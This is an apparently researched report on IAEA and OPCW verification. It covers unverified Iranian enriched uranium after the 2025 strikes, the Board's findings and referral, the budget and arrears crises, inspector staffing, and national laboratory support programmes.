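The first row is the most urgent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The agency estimated the remaining 8 kg from the plants' past operating records. That 8 kg contains nearly 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity.

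The agency aims to check such material every month, but by late November 2026 it had not done so for more than 17 months. The whole stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent would amount to about 650 kg of uranium hexafluoride. As a solid, this takes up only about 130 litres, so it would be easy to move in small cylinders and hard to find again.

Most of the stock may still be where it was. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says it likely survived the 2025 strikes. In June 2026, Grossi said the "widespread impression" was that it remained near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel. Murphy reported that the agency believes more than 200 kg is at one site. Even if inspectors confirmed 200 kg there, they would still have to account for up to 241 kg more, or almost six significant quantities.

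### Diversion, missing assurance and breach

Public arguments about Iran often run together three statements that need different evidence.

| Statement | Has the IAEA made it? |
|---|---|
| Iran diverted declared nuclear material | No |
| The agency cannot verify that Iran diverted none | Yes, both the secretariat and the Board |
| Iran breached its safeguards obligations | Yes, the Board in June 2025 and again in June 2026 |

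The agency would need evidence of what happened to the uranium to accuse Iran of diversion. It can show that Iran breached its obligations without knowing where the uranium is, by comparing what Iran was required to provide with what the record shows it provided. Iran could have broken its duty to report even if every cylinder stayed in the tunnels.

The Board has also widened its finding of breach, which in 2025 concerned undeclared material. On 10 June 2026 it voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to add Iran's failure to provide the information and access needed to check its declared material. The resolution has the same title as the IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

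A refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of guilt since the strikes, because even an honest state is more likely to refuse after being bombed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has diverted material, and that a state which had done so would refuse inspectors 90 per cent of the time. If an honest state would refuse only 10 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the observer's estimate to 69 per cent. If an honest state that had just been bombed would refuse 70 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the estimate only to 24 per cent.

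### Who decides what happens next

The secretariat (Grossi and his staff) can request access and report what inspectors found and what they could not check. It cannot punish a state.

The Board can find a state in non-compliance and call on it to correct the violation. Under the agency's Statute, the Board must then report the finding to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board can also cut the state's technical assistance, and the agency can suspend the state's membership rights. The Security Council can make binding demands, impose sanctions or authorise force, but this needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.

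The Statute gives the Board no deadline for its report. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists five meetings between June 2025 and June 2026 at which the Board delayed the report to give Iran more time. The four governments concluded that the delays had achieved nothing, because inspectors had no access to any facility in the three months before the September meeting. The Board made its report that month, about 15 months after the original finding.

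In 2006 the Security Council responded to a report from the Board by ordering Iran to halt certain nuclear activities. When Iran didn't, the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. Russia and China voted against the Board's 2026 report and said that it lacked a legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Both can veto any new Security Council measure. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

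The four governments said the report was necessary to protect the agency's authority and show that safeguards were not optional. That may be true, but the report gave them little new leverage over Iran. The Council was already receiving Grossi's reports, and in the four governments' view the old sanctions had been back in force for almost a year.

### Can a state under attack suspend inspections?

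Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Iran said removing the threats would create the conditions for more cooperation. In 2025, its ambassador, Reza Najafi, had already blamed the attacks for the situation (*Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*).

Iran also fears that its enemies could use what inspectors learn to choose targets. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, published by the partisan Iranian outlet ABNA24, gives this as a reason Iran demands guarantees before inspectors return. The fear grew when the US State Department offered a $20 million reward for information on Iran's nuclear work. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), Iran said the offer could tempt inspectors to spy, and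 Grossi wrote back that inspectors would protect confidential information.

The agency maintains that the agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. Grossi told Iran in February that it could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of threats. He has accepted that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has offered to adapt procedures to Iran's security concerns. In October he told the Security Council that access was Iran's "legal obligation", as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports. He also suggested that an updated Cairo agreement could help.

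Iran's practical argument is strongest for bombed halls and tunnels, which may be unsafe to enter. It is weaker for the undamaged laboratories in Tehran, where inspectors worked in late 2025. Iran has also continued to admit inspectors to Bushehr, even though an attack in 2026 damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Danger at the sites doesn't prevent Iran from writing a report, but Iran's security concern still applies, because a report listing each cylinder's location would give attackers a list of targets if it leaked.

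Neither side had moved by late November. In a report on 13 November, Grossi encouraged "technical and gradual measures" to let inspectors return, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). When the Board met the following week, the United States, Britain, France and Germany said that no technical reason prevented access to the damaged sites. Najafi replied that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state media outlet.

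On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). When the first strikes began in 2025, Grossi had said that nuclear facilities must never be attacked and cited resolutions that call such attacks violations of the UN Charter.

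### Rebuilding a baseline

If Iran let the inspectors back in, they would need a new baseline, meaning a verified account of what Iran has now, and would probably have to build it in this order:

1. Iran reports what material was at each bombed site, where it is now and how much it believes the strikes destroyed. It also sends updated designs of the buildings.
2. The two sides agree on safe ways in. Workers may have to clear unexploded bombs and shore up tunnels, and hexafluoride from a damaged cylinder forms a toxic, corrosive gas when it meets moist air.
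3. Inspectors compare each cylinder's number with their old list, weigh it, measure its enrichment and attach a new seal. They send samples from some cylinders to a laboratory.
4. They measure the uranium scattered in the debris.
5. Analysts compare the total with the estimate for June 2025, allowing for anything Iran says it has processed since.

If inspectors found every cylinder intact, the long gap in access would matter much less for this stock, because a full recount would show that no uranium was missing. Laboratories could compare the isotopes with earlier measurements to check that nobody had swapped the contents.

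Inspectors would get another chance to measure each cylinder if the uranium were diluted under supervision, as the June memorandum proposed. Diluting 440.9 kg from 60 to 3.67 per cent would take about 8.4 tonnes of natural uranium.

The recount would be much less certain if the strikes had destroyed many cylinders. Suppose Iran presented 200 kg and said the other 240.9 kg lay scattered under collapsed halls. If inspectors could measure the scattered material only with the 25 per cent error that the IAEA expects for nuclear waste, the standard deviation would be about 60 kg of uranium. That amount would contain 36 kg of uranium-235, almost one and a half significant quantities, so Iran could have removed enough for a bomb without inspectors detecting it from the material balance.

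The centrifuges are harder to account for because the agency has had no complete count since February 2021. Inspectors could interview workers and examine production records, purchases of special steel and carbon fibre, and any recordings from 2021 and 2022 that Iran still has. But Iran alone has held these records for years. If Iran had made 10,000 centrifuges since 2021 and analysts could estimate the number only to within 10 per cent, 1,000 could be missing without anyone noticing. That is several times as many as a small secret plant would need.

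Inspectors would need the wider access of the Additional Protocol to look for such a plant, and the agency says it cannot give credible assurance about undeclared activity until Iran applies the protocol. The older questions about uranium traces would also remain open, because they concern material that Iran never declared. Inspectors could account for all 440.9 kg and still not know what happened to that undeclared material.

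## Paying for inspections and staffing them

Iran's government kept IAEA inspectors away from most of its nuclear sites after June 2025. In 2026, the IAEA and the OPCW were also running out of money for inspections.

Governments can underfund an agency by approving a budget that is too small for the work, or by approving an adequate budget and then not paying it. A small budget weakens inspections gradually as prices and the workload rise, while unpaid dues can stop them within months.

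### Compulsory and voluntary money

Most of the money for inspections comes from assessed contributions, the shares of the regular budget that member states must pay. The agencies base these shares on the UN's scale, which depends mainly on national income and runs from 0.001 per cent to 22 per cent. The OPCW's members owe about €80 million for 2026, so the states with the lowest share owe around €800 each, while the United States owes about €17 million.

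A few governments therefore decide whether an agency has cash. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026) reports that the United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the IAEA's regular budget, which is divided among members using an adjusted version of the UN scale.

Governments can also make voluntary "extrabudgetary" contributions, which donors often earmark for particular uses. The figures below come from the IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

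| IAEA resources for 2026 | € million |
|---|---|
| Nuclear verification, mainly safeguards | 171.4 |
| Other operating programmes | 264.7 |
| Capital investment | 6.0 |
| **Regular budget** | **442.1** |
| Planned operations without regular funding | 159.4 |
| Planned investment without regular funding | 28.2 |
| Technical cooperation with member states | 129.1 |

Verification takes 39 per cent of the operating budget. The agency has no regular funding for €159.4 million of operations across all its programmes. It hopes donors will pay for this work, and has to drop or postpone it if they don't.

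Voluntary money can arrive quickly and pay for something the wider membership would not support. But Carlson and Tilemann warn that it can give donors too much influence over an agency's priorities and make its work look less neutral. It can also leave an agency with money it can't use where the need is greatest. In November 2026 Germany gave the OPCW €1.4 million and Spain gave €350,000. Both gifts went to funds for purposes such as training and the Syria missions, so they did not reduce the gap in the operating budget, according to El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026).

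### Budgets that stay the same

Large contributors have tried to limit spending since the 1960s, when the main Western payers began coordinating through what became known as the Geneva Group. According to Carlson and Tilemann, the group began to insist in the 1980s on zero real growth across the UN system, which meant budgets could rise only as fast as prices. It later moved to zero nominal growth, which holds a budget at the same cash figure, so inflation reduces what the money can buy.

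Neither policy allows for extra work. Suppose an agency starts with a budget of 100 and prices rise by 3 per cent a year, while the number of facilities it has to inspect rises by 2 per cent a year. After ten years, the two policies give these results:

| Policy | Budget in cash | What it buys | What it buys per facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero real growth | 134 | 100 | 82 |
| Zero nominal growth | 100 | 74 | 61 |

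The IAEA's secretariat proposed zero real growth for 2026 and 2027, but member states agreed on zero nominal growth, which cut the proposal by €51 million in total. Prices were expected to rise by 3.8 per cent a year, so the proposed budget would have been about €459 million for 2026 and €476 million for 2027. The final budget was €442.1 million for each year. The secretariat found efficiencies worth €4.4 million, or about 9 per cent of the cut.

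Since 2016, the safeguards budget has roughly kept pace with inflation. It was between €130 million and €140 million that year, so the 2026 figure is 22 to 32 per cent higher in cash terms, and euro-area prices have risen by about 30 per cent. Meanwhile, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards has grown by roughly 15 to 20 per cent. The number of facilities and other locations has risen from a little under 1,300 to more than 1,400, and at least 15 more states have brought Additional Protocols into force.

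The agency therefore has about 15 to 20 per cent less to spend on each unit of material than it had ten years ago. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because much of the new material is spent fuel, and a sealed cask needs little attention once inspectors have verified its contents. But the IAEA also has to evaluate more states under Additional Protocols, which takes a lot of staff time at headquarters.

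The OPCW's budget was squeezed for longer. In 2021 its then director-general, Fernando Arias, said a decade of inflation had reduced the organisation's purchasing power so much that it could not maintain its programmes under zero nominal growth (quoted in *OPCW*, an account of that year's conference on the specialist website The Trench). Members allowed a limited version of zero real growth for 2022 and 2023, but for 2026 they again froze their assessed contributions in cash terms, according to Canada (2025).

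Even governments that object to zero-growth budgets accept them. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) told an IAEA committee that repeated zero-growth budgets were real cuts and could not continue indefinitely without affecting the agency's work. It still said that EU members would support the 2027 budget as it stood, for the sake of consensus.

### Dues that arrive late or not at all

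An agency has to pay salaries and rent every month, whether or not its members have paid their contributions. Since the 1980s, the United States has usually paid late in the calendar year, partly because its budget year starts in October. Agencies therefore keep a reserve, called a working capital fund, to pay their bills until the money arrives.

The IAEA and the OPCW have small reserves. The IAEA's reserve has been about €15 million, which covers less than two weeks of spending. Its secretariat wants to raise that to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million, and the European Union supports the increase. The OPCW's target is €8 million to €9 million, which would cover a little over five weeks.

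If the United States and China paid nothing one year and every other member paid in full, the IAEA's dues would cover its spending until about 20 July. The present reserve would extend this to the beginning of August and the larger one to about 20 August, so even the larger reserve couldn't replace the missing payments, though it would help if they were only late.

In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid that year's dues, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The agency had a similar shortage in 2023, which ended after members responded with payments in 2024.

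The IAEA kept inspecting in August 2026, when its inspectors measured the newly disclosed uranium in Syria, and in October they were still working at Bushehr. But on 9 September Carlson and Tilemann described the funding crisis as ongoing and said that both the United States and China had increasingly failed to pay on time. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) said in October that two leading nonproliferation agencies faced American funding limits, although the State Department had said their work directly advanced American security.

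The OPCW came closer to a shutdown. It approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and urged members to pay within 30 days of receiving the bill (OPCW, 2025). At the time, 32 states were already in arrears. By October 2026 the OPCW had received less than 65 per cent of the year's dues, according to Life.ru's *ОЗХО приостановит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов на €20 млн* (2026).

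On 23 November the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was in a "precarious situation" (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). About €20 million, a quarter of the budget, was still missing. She said she had asked every division to pause operational work from 1 December and review its plans for 2027 (TASS, *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*, 2026).

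She also gave a later deadline. Unless the arrears arrived very soon, the OPCW would have to suspend its planned operations from 1 January to meet its financial obligations, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026). At the end of November there was still no news of a payment large enough to prevent this.

The United States accounted for most of the shortfall. It had paid only a fifth of its €17 million by October, according to Gregory Koblentz, a chemical and biological weapons specialist quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). If it paid nothing more before the meeting, it still owed €13.6 million, about two-thirds of the shortfall, and other members owed the rest.

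The OPCW had already used up its reserve. If it had spent its planned budget evenly through the year, its €63 million in income and the €8 million reserve would have lasted until about 8 November. The OPCW presumably made the money last longer by spending less than planned.

Inspections are vulnerable in a cash shortage because an agency can stop travel more easily than salaries. If salaries, rent and other fixed costs take 70 per cent of a budget, a 25 per cent shortfall over the whole year would remove five-sixths of the money for everything else, including flights, equipment and security for teams in dangerous places. The OPCW's pause also covered work partly funded by voluntary contributions, such as deployments to Syria, because that work depends on the same organisation.

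When members pay their dues late, the OPCW can be short of cash during the year and still show a surplus in its accounts. It had €3.4 million left over from 2023. Judging by past years, this was mostly because dues came in after the year's work was over. In late 2025, members put about €1.75 million of it into digital and physical security and €438,000 into a new fund for Syria, and kept the rest for the general budgets of 2026 and 2027.

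Late payers face little formal punishment. At both the IAEA and the OPCW, a state loses its vote only when its arrears reach two years' dues. The United States could owe the OPCW almost €34 million, or about 40 per cent of the organisation's annual budget, before losing its vote. Carlson and Tilemann think the rule has been enough to prevent long defaults at the IAEA, but it doesn't prevent months of delay.

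The CTBTO has a stricter rule, under which a signatory loses its vote if it has not paid within a year of being billed. Its signatories contribute roughly $130 million a year, even though the test-ban treaty is not in force. The monitoring stations need continuous funding because they wear out and need repairs. Members can also withhold money from work they dislike. From 2001, the United States refused for years to pay its share of the cost of preparing for on-site inspections, but kept funding the monitoring network.

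### Who the inspectors are

Published counts of IAEA inspectors are usually between 250 and 400, and they differ partly because some technicians and analysts also have inspector status. Carlson and Tilemann give a higher figure of "some 800", which is close to the size of the whole Department of Safeguards, including its analysts, technicians, programmers and office staff.

Inspectors spent about 14,000 days in the field in 2025, which supports the lower figures. Split equally among 800 people, that would be only 17 or 18 days each, very little for someone whose main job is inspection. Among 300 inspectors, it would be about 47 days each.

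Most recruits have a degree in science or engineering and several years' experience at a nuclear plant, a laboratory or a national regulator. The agency tries to hire from many countries, but people with this experience are concentrated in a few. New inspectors take an introductory course lasting several months, which includes practice at a working facility, and then accompany experienced colleagues. If member states gave the agency more money in January, it could buy cameras that year but could not expect many extra inspections until the next.

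The IAEA's Board has to approve each inspector, and so does each state the inspector will visit. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the agency sends the state the inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. The Additional Protocol makes this easier by treating silence as acceptance after three months. A state can later withdraw its acceptance. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the director general can take the matter to the Board.

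States want the power to reject inspectors because a foreign inspector might be a spy, but they can also use it to pressure the agency. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. The IAEA said this removed about a third of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. The agency could send others, but they did not know the Iranian plants as well.

The OPCW similarly sends its members a list of inspectors, and each state has 30 days to reject anyone on it. A state can't reject an inspector after learning that the person is coming for a challenge inspection.

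The IAEA pays inspectors' salaries from its regular budget rather than from voluntary contributions, so that no donor appears to be paying for inspectors to investigate a rival. A rich government can therefore buy the agency a new detector much more easily than it can provide someone to use it in an inspection. Governments lend specialists for research and technical support, but they don't replace inspectors.

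OPCW staff can normally serve for no more than seven years. Members wanted to avoid a permanent bureaucracy, share the jobs among more countries and bring in people with recent experience of the chemical industry. The limit considerably reduces the expertise that inspectors build up on the job. If 100 inspectors each stayed for exactly seven years, about 14 would leave every year and the average inspector would have three and a half years' experience. If each stayed for 20 years, five would leave every year and the average would be ten years.

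The limit is a particular problem for work that has become rare. An inspector who joined in July 2023, when the last declared chemical stockpile was about to be destroyed, would normally have to leave by July 2030. After that, without exceptions to the rule, nobody on the staff would have watched a large American or Russian destruction plant operate. Some would have experience with the old Japanese weapons in China or the bombs found in Syria, but these operations are much smaller.

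The IAEA also normally limits professional staff to seven years but makes more exceptions, especially for people with skills that are hard to replace. The CTBTO has a seven-year limit too. It must train new analysts to recognise explosions among thousands of natural events, and they may work for years without seeing a real nuclear test.

Budget pressure can make these problems worse. The IAEA has looked for savings in staff benefits. The European Union supports this but warned that the agency must still be able to recruit and keep good people. Qualified specialists can often earn more in industry without spending weeks away from home.

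### The cost of a day in the field

In 2023 IAEA inspectors spent about 14,000 days in the field at roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations:

14,000 / 1,300 ≈ 11 days per site

Inspection time varies widely around this average. If 20 large plants each took 200 days, they would use 4,000 days, and the other 1,280 sites would average fewer than eight. Each inspector's day is counted separately, so two inspectors at a reactor for three days use six days. The total also includes some travel and rest days, so inspectors spend even less time checking material.

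Dividing the 2026 safeguards budget by 14,000 field days gives an approximate cost per day:

€171.4 million / 14,000 ≈ €12,200

Very little of this average cost goes on flights and hotels, because the budget also covers cameras, seals, laboratory work, satellite images and the staff who evaluate each state. At this average, a site that receives 11 field days a year accounts for about €135,000. If prices rose by 3.8 per cent and the budget did not, the lost purchasing power would equal about 510 field days.

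An extra day of inspection costs much less than the average day because the agency already has the laboratories and analysts. The OPCW's budget gives a rough idea of the difference. Its members approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, and raised the verification budget by about €963,000 between the two years. If the whole increase paid for the 31 additional inspections, each would cost about €31,000. Dividing the entire 2026 verification budget by 210 gives €158,000 per inspection, but that budget also pays for other work, such as checking the destruction of weapons.

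Another 210 inspections a year, at €31,000 each, would cost about €6.5 million, or 8 per cent of the OPCW's budget. The average interval between visits to a site would fall from about 24 years to 12. The real cost would probably be higher because the OPCW would need to recruit more inspectors, but the estimate suggests that a fairly small budget increase could pay for many more visits. The organisation's shortfall in 2026 was about three times the estimated €6.5 million.

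A new agreement with a single country can raise an agency's costs and staffing needs. When the Iran nuclear deal was agreed in 2015, the IAEA estimated that the extra monitoring would cost €9.2 million a year, about 7 per cent of its safeguards budget at the time. Voluntary contributions could pay for much of the equipment, but the inspectors needed regular funding. The agency also had to move experienced staff from work on other countries while it trained replacements.

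Restoring the baseline in Iran could take even more effort. If 20 inspectors each spent 150 days there in the first year after access resumed, that would take 3,000 field days, more than a fifth of the agency's worldwide total for 2025. The agency could not hire and train 20 new people in time, so inspectors would have to make fewer visits elsewhere or spend more days travelling.

### Doing more with fewer visits

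Agencies have avoided some cuts by changing how they inspect. The IAEA has saved the most through integrated safeguards, which combine ordinary inspections with the Additional Protocol in states that have received the "broader conclusion" that all their nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency can visit these states less often because its timeliness goals, the target times for detecting diversion, are longer there.

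Suppose a country has 20 reactors and inspectors check each spent fuel pool every three months, making 80 visits a year. With a one-year timeliness goal, they could visit each reactor once for a full inspection and make short-notice visits to four reactors chosen at random, for a total of 24 visits. If each visit took two inspectors two days, the annual effort would fall from 320 person-days in the field to 96.

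The operator still can't know which reactors will get the extra visits. But a given reactor would get one only about once every five years, so the agency would rely more on cameras and its evaluation of the whole state. It would also be less likely to catch a diversion soon after it happened. The saving applies only in countries the agency already has confidence in, so it doesn't reduce the work in the hardest cases.

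Other savings come from better organisation and equipment:

- Remote data transmission means fewer trips to collect recordings.
- The IAEA has offices in Toronto and Tokyo, so inspectors don't have to fly from Vienna for every visit to countries with many facilities.
- In European Union countries, the IAEA shares equipment and some inspection work with the Union's own nuclear inspectors, although it reaches its own conclusions.
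- OPCW inspectors often visit two chemical plants on the same trip.

Some of these methods save money only after an upfront investment, which a tight budget can delay. An unattended camera may replace several visits a year, but the agency has to buy it, install it and protect its data. The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 includes only €6 million for capital investment across the whole organisation, and the agency hopes donors will provide another €28.2 million.

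### The donors' argument

Large contributors have reasonable arguments for holding budgets down. Each OPCW member has one vote, whether it pays €800 or €17 million, so a majority could approve spending and pay very little of it. An organisation that expects its budget to rise every year also has less reason to stop work that is no longer useful. Without pressure from the main contributors, the IAEA might have been slower to replace visits with cameras or to reduce routine inspections in countries such as Canada and Japan.

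Grossi expressed some sympathy with this view in August 2026, while he was running for UN secretary-general. Speaking about the UN as a whole, he said he did not find it "illogical" for the United States to withhold or delay payments when it paid 22 to 25 per cent of the costs and disliked the institution's direction. He said other large contributors privately agreed with much of the American criticism, but he also called assessed contributions an obligation, according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*.

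On 24 November a US State Department spokesperson declined to comment on particular payments but said the United States wanted the OPCW to fulfil its mission and use its budget as efficiently as possible, according to Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026).

Critics reply that a uniform limit on growth ignores what each organisation has to do. The IAEA's safeguards agreements require it to verify the material at a new reactor even if its budget hasn't grown. Carlson and Tilemann want governments to judge each agency's needs on their merits. They also point out that some governments insist on a small regular budget and then pay separately for the programmes they consider vital. This gives those governments more control but doesn't necessarily save them money.

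Efficiency is a much weaker argument for not paying a budget that members have already approved. Before the crisis began, OPCW members had agreed to hold their 2026 contributions at the previous year's cash level. Withholding dues after that halted travel and made staff spend their time on emergency financial plans, without removing a wasteful programme or most fixed costs. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, wrote in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons while Syria's new government was finally letting inspectors reach the weapons that Assad had hidden.

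## How national laboratories supply technical expertise

Besides funding, inspectors need instruments designed for their work and tested on real uranium and plutonium, and new recruits need to learn what a reprocessing plant looks like inside. The IAEA has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, but it has no power reactor, enrichment plant or fuel factory. According to the IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2018—2019* (2018), the agency has no dedicated budget for research and development and lacks some of the facilities and nuclear materials it needs to train inspectors, test equipment and keep sample analysis accurate.

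Governments own or license the laboratories that have the necessary expertise. Many of the best-equipped ones are in countries with nuclear weapons, because the skills needed to make a weapon also help to detect one. For example, the Atomic Weapons Establishment at Aldermaston makes Britain's nuclear warheads and also analyses particles for the IAEA. The IAEA therefore depends on laboratories owned by states whose compliance it assesses.

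The IAEA could become more independent by building its own test plants. But these would be very expensive, and its members would have to let an international body hold large amounts of plutonium and learn how centrifuges work. Governments instead give the agency research, equipment, training and experts through Member State Support Programmes. In 2012 voluntary contributions paid for €25.5 million of safeguards spending, or about 17 per cent of the total, according to figures from Stern and Pepper. Some help, such as letting inspectors practise in a working nuclear plant, is hard to price.

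### One request from start to finish

The online enrichment monitor, which measures uranium gas as it flows through a pipe, is one example. In June 2006 IAEA planners wrote a model plan for inspecting centrifuge plants. The plan called for timely detection of both the diversion of declared uranium and the misuse of a plant to make undeclared material, according to an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report, *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5" Sch40 SS Pipe*. The world's enrichment capacity was growing while the agency's budget was tight, so the agency needed an instrument that could monitor the gas when no inspector was there.

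When the IAEA needs outside help, it normally sends a formal task proposal to a support programme. In the United States, a committee from the State Department, the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the nuclear regulator decides which proposals to accept, according to the International Safeguards Project Office's *The U.S. Support Program to IAEA Safeguards*. The office, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, then finds a laboratory or company to do the work. The IAEA and the support programme each appoint someone to oversee the task.

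Oak Ridge and Los Alamos developed the monitor with help from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), according to the NNSA (2016), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. The laboratories had to test it on particular sizes of steel pipe, because a thicker wall stops more of the gamma rays that the detector counts. They then tried prototypes at an enrichment plant. Ely, Lebrun and colleagues, three from the IAEA and four from the laboratories, reported that the design used the IAEA's latest data security methods and caused little disruption to the plant.

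The prototypes were not yet ready for inspectors. The IAEA used them to develop sturdier systems for the field (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016, *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*). The agency tests all equipment for safety, reliability, performance and resistance to tampering before authorising it. The state where inspectors want to use the equipment must also approve it.

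In 2016, about ten years after writing its model plan, the IAEA installed the monitor at Natanz to check that Iran was keeping to the enrichment limit in the 2015 deal. The laboratories are still improving the technology. In January 2026, PNNL (2026) described a successor, UGES, which it expects to be more accurate and cheaper to use.

Several countries may contribute to one instrument. For the robot that checks spent fuel pools, Sweden and Finland helped the agency run tests at nuclear facilities, and Australia supplied software to help the robot work by itself.

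### The 24 support programmes

The IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes* lists 24 active support programmes. The European Commission runs one, and individual states, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa, run the other 23. The United States started the first in 1977 with $2.6 million, which officials expected to meet all the safeguards department's needs. By 2002 the US programme's annual funding had risen to $11.2 million. By 2012 it and a related Energy Department programme were together providing over $25 million a year in money and other help.

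| Programme | Period | Contribution | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1977 to 2013 | Over $300 million | Over 1,200 |
| Britain | April 2021 to March 2024 | Over £5 million | Over 35 |
| European Commission | 1981 to 2010 | Mostly research, materials and training | Over 110 |

The average American task cost about $250,000. The British programme spent about £140,000 on each task over three years, although some of its tasks had started much earlier.

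The American programme draws on 16 national laboratories and many companies. Los Alamos develops instruments for measuring nuclear material, Sandia works on cameras and looks for weaknesses in equipment, and Lawrence Livermore helps with environmental sampling. The Brookhaven office that coordinates this work had only nine staff in February 2024, including one in Vienna (Brookhaven National Laboratory, 2024). Five monitored tasks. If the programme still had about 100 active tasks, as it did in 2013, each monitor would have had about 20.

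The United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory (UKNNL) runs Britain's support programme for IAEA safeguards on behalf of the government's energy department. UKNNL's *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards* describes how staff compare each IAEA proposal with Britain's capabilities and priorities before accepting or declining it. The programme analyses samples at two laboratories and runs two centres that collect published information about other countries' nuclear research and industry.

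Britain also trains inspectors. In 2008 the IAEA asked to use the centrifuge plant at Capenhurst for a course on short-notice inspections, including access to the halls where the machines run. The course now rotates between Capenhurst and plants in Germany and the Netherlands, all owned by Urenco. In another British course, former diplomats teach senior inspectors how to handle disagreements with officials and plant staff.

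In the year to June 2025, the IAEA held 78 courses for its safeguards staff. Of these, 34 took place outside Vienna, mostly at member states' nuclear facilities. Eleven new inspectors completed the six-month introductory course.

This training depends on plants that a country may later close. From about 1995 to 2001, Brookhaven taught inspectors how to check the design of research reactors and gave them tours of its own. The course stopped after those reactors shut down and resumed only when Belgium offered facilities at Mol. Britain closed its last reprocessing plant in 2022, so inspectors can no longer see one in normal operation there.

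### Experts on loan

A cost-free expert is a specialist who works at an agency while a member state pays. At the IAEA, these experts become agency officials for a limited time, and the donor state reimburses their salaries and overheads. Consultants usually work part-time and remain employees of their own organisation, so their loyalties may be more divided.

By 2013 the United States had sent the IAEA 188 cost-free experts and 25 junior professionals, who had worked a combined 688 years, or just over three years each. Three of the experts were engineers who helped the agency set up remote monitoring. The donor country also benefits, because the experts can return home with detailed knowledge of how the agency works.

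The arrangement can provide a rare skill quickly, but the IAEA also uses it for ongoing work. A British satellite analyst began a two-year term in January 2020 and stayed until 2025. Britain also paid for an expert to help the department with press and public communications. When one of these experts leaves, the agency has to find another donor, pay for the post itself or go without the work.

The agency is extending this dependence to recruitment. In 2024 it began seeking donors to fund up to 20 junior technical posts, hoping some recruits would become its future specialists. This could widen the pool of candidates, since people of over 100 nationalities have already applied. But the recruits will need permanent jobs when the donors' money runs out.

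### Where the agency needs most help

The IAEA listed 17 top needs for outside support in January 2026. The table groups them by the kind of work involved.

| Kind of work | Number of top needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software, data and computer skills | 5 | Artificial intelligence tools for analysts |
| New inspection methods for reactors and enrichment plants | 3 | Small reactors and reactors on ships |
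| Instruments and cameras | 3 | A better device for finding fuel rods missing from an assembly |
| Sample analysis | 3 | More laboratories for environmental samples |
| Satellite data | 1 | Radar and heat images |
| Recovery from a disaster or cyberattack | 1 | Continuing to draw safeguards conclusions |
| Support for national nuclear authorities | 1 | Training the staff who prepare declarations |

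Software is the largest group, but the agency could buy much of it from companies if it had the money. The agency depends much more on governments when the work requires nuclear material, a working plant or a secret design. For example, companies are developing at least 50 types of small reactor, and the agency wants to know how each works before anyone builds it, because leaving space in a design for a camera or detector is much easier than cutting through a finished wall.

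Dating uranium particles is another top need, and few laboratories can do it. An accurate date could tell the agency whether a suspicious particle came from an old programme or a new one. Uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230, so the amount of thorium shows roughly when someone last purified the uranium. A typical particle of natural uranium contains ten billion uranium atoms, but only about 550,000 are uranium-234, and around 30 of these will have become thorium after 20 years. A particle of the same size enriched to 90 per cent would have over 5,000 thorium atoms after the same time, which is still extremely few to measure.

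### Checking the laboratories' results

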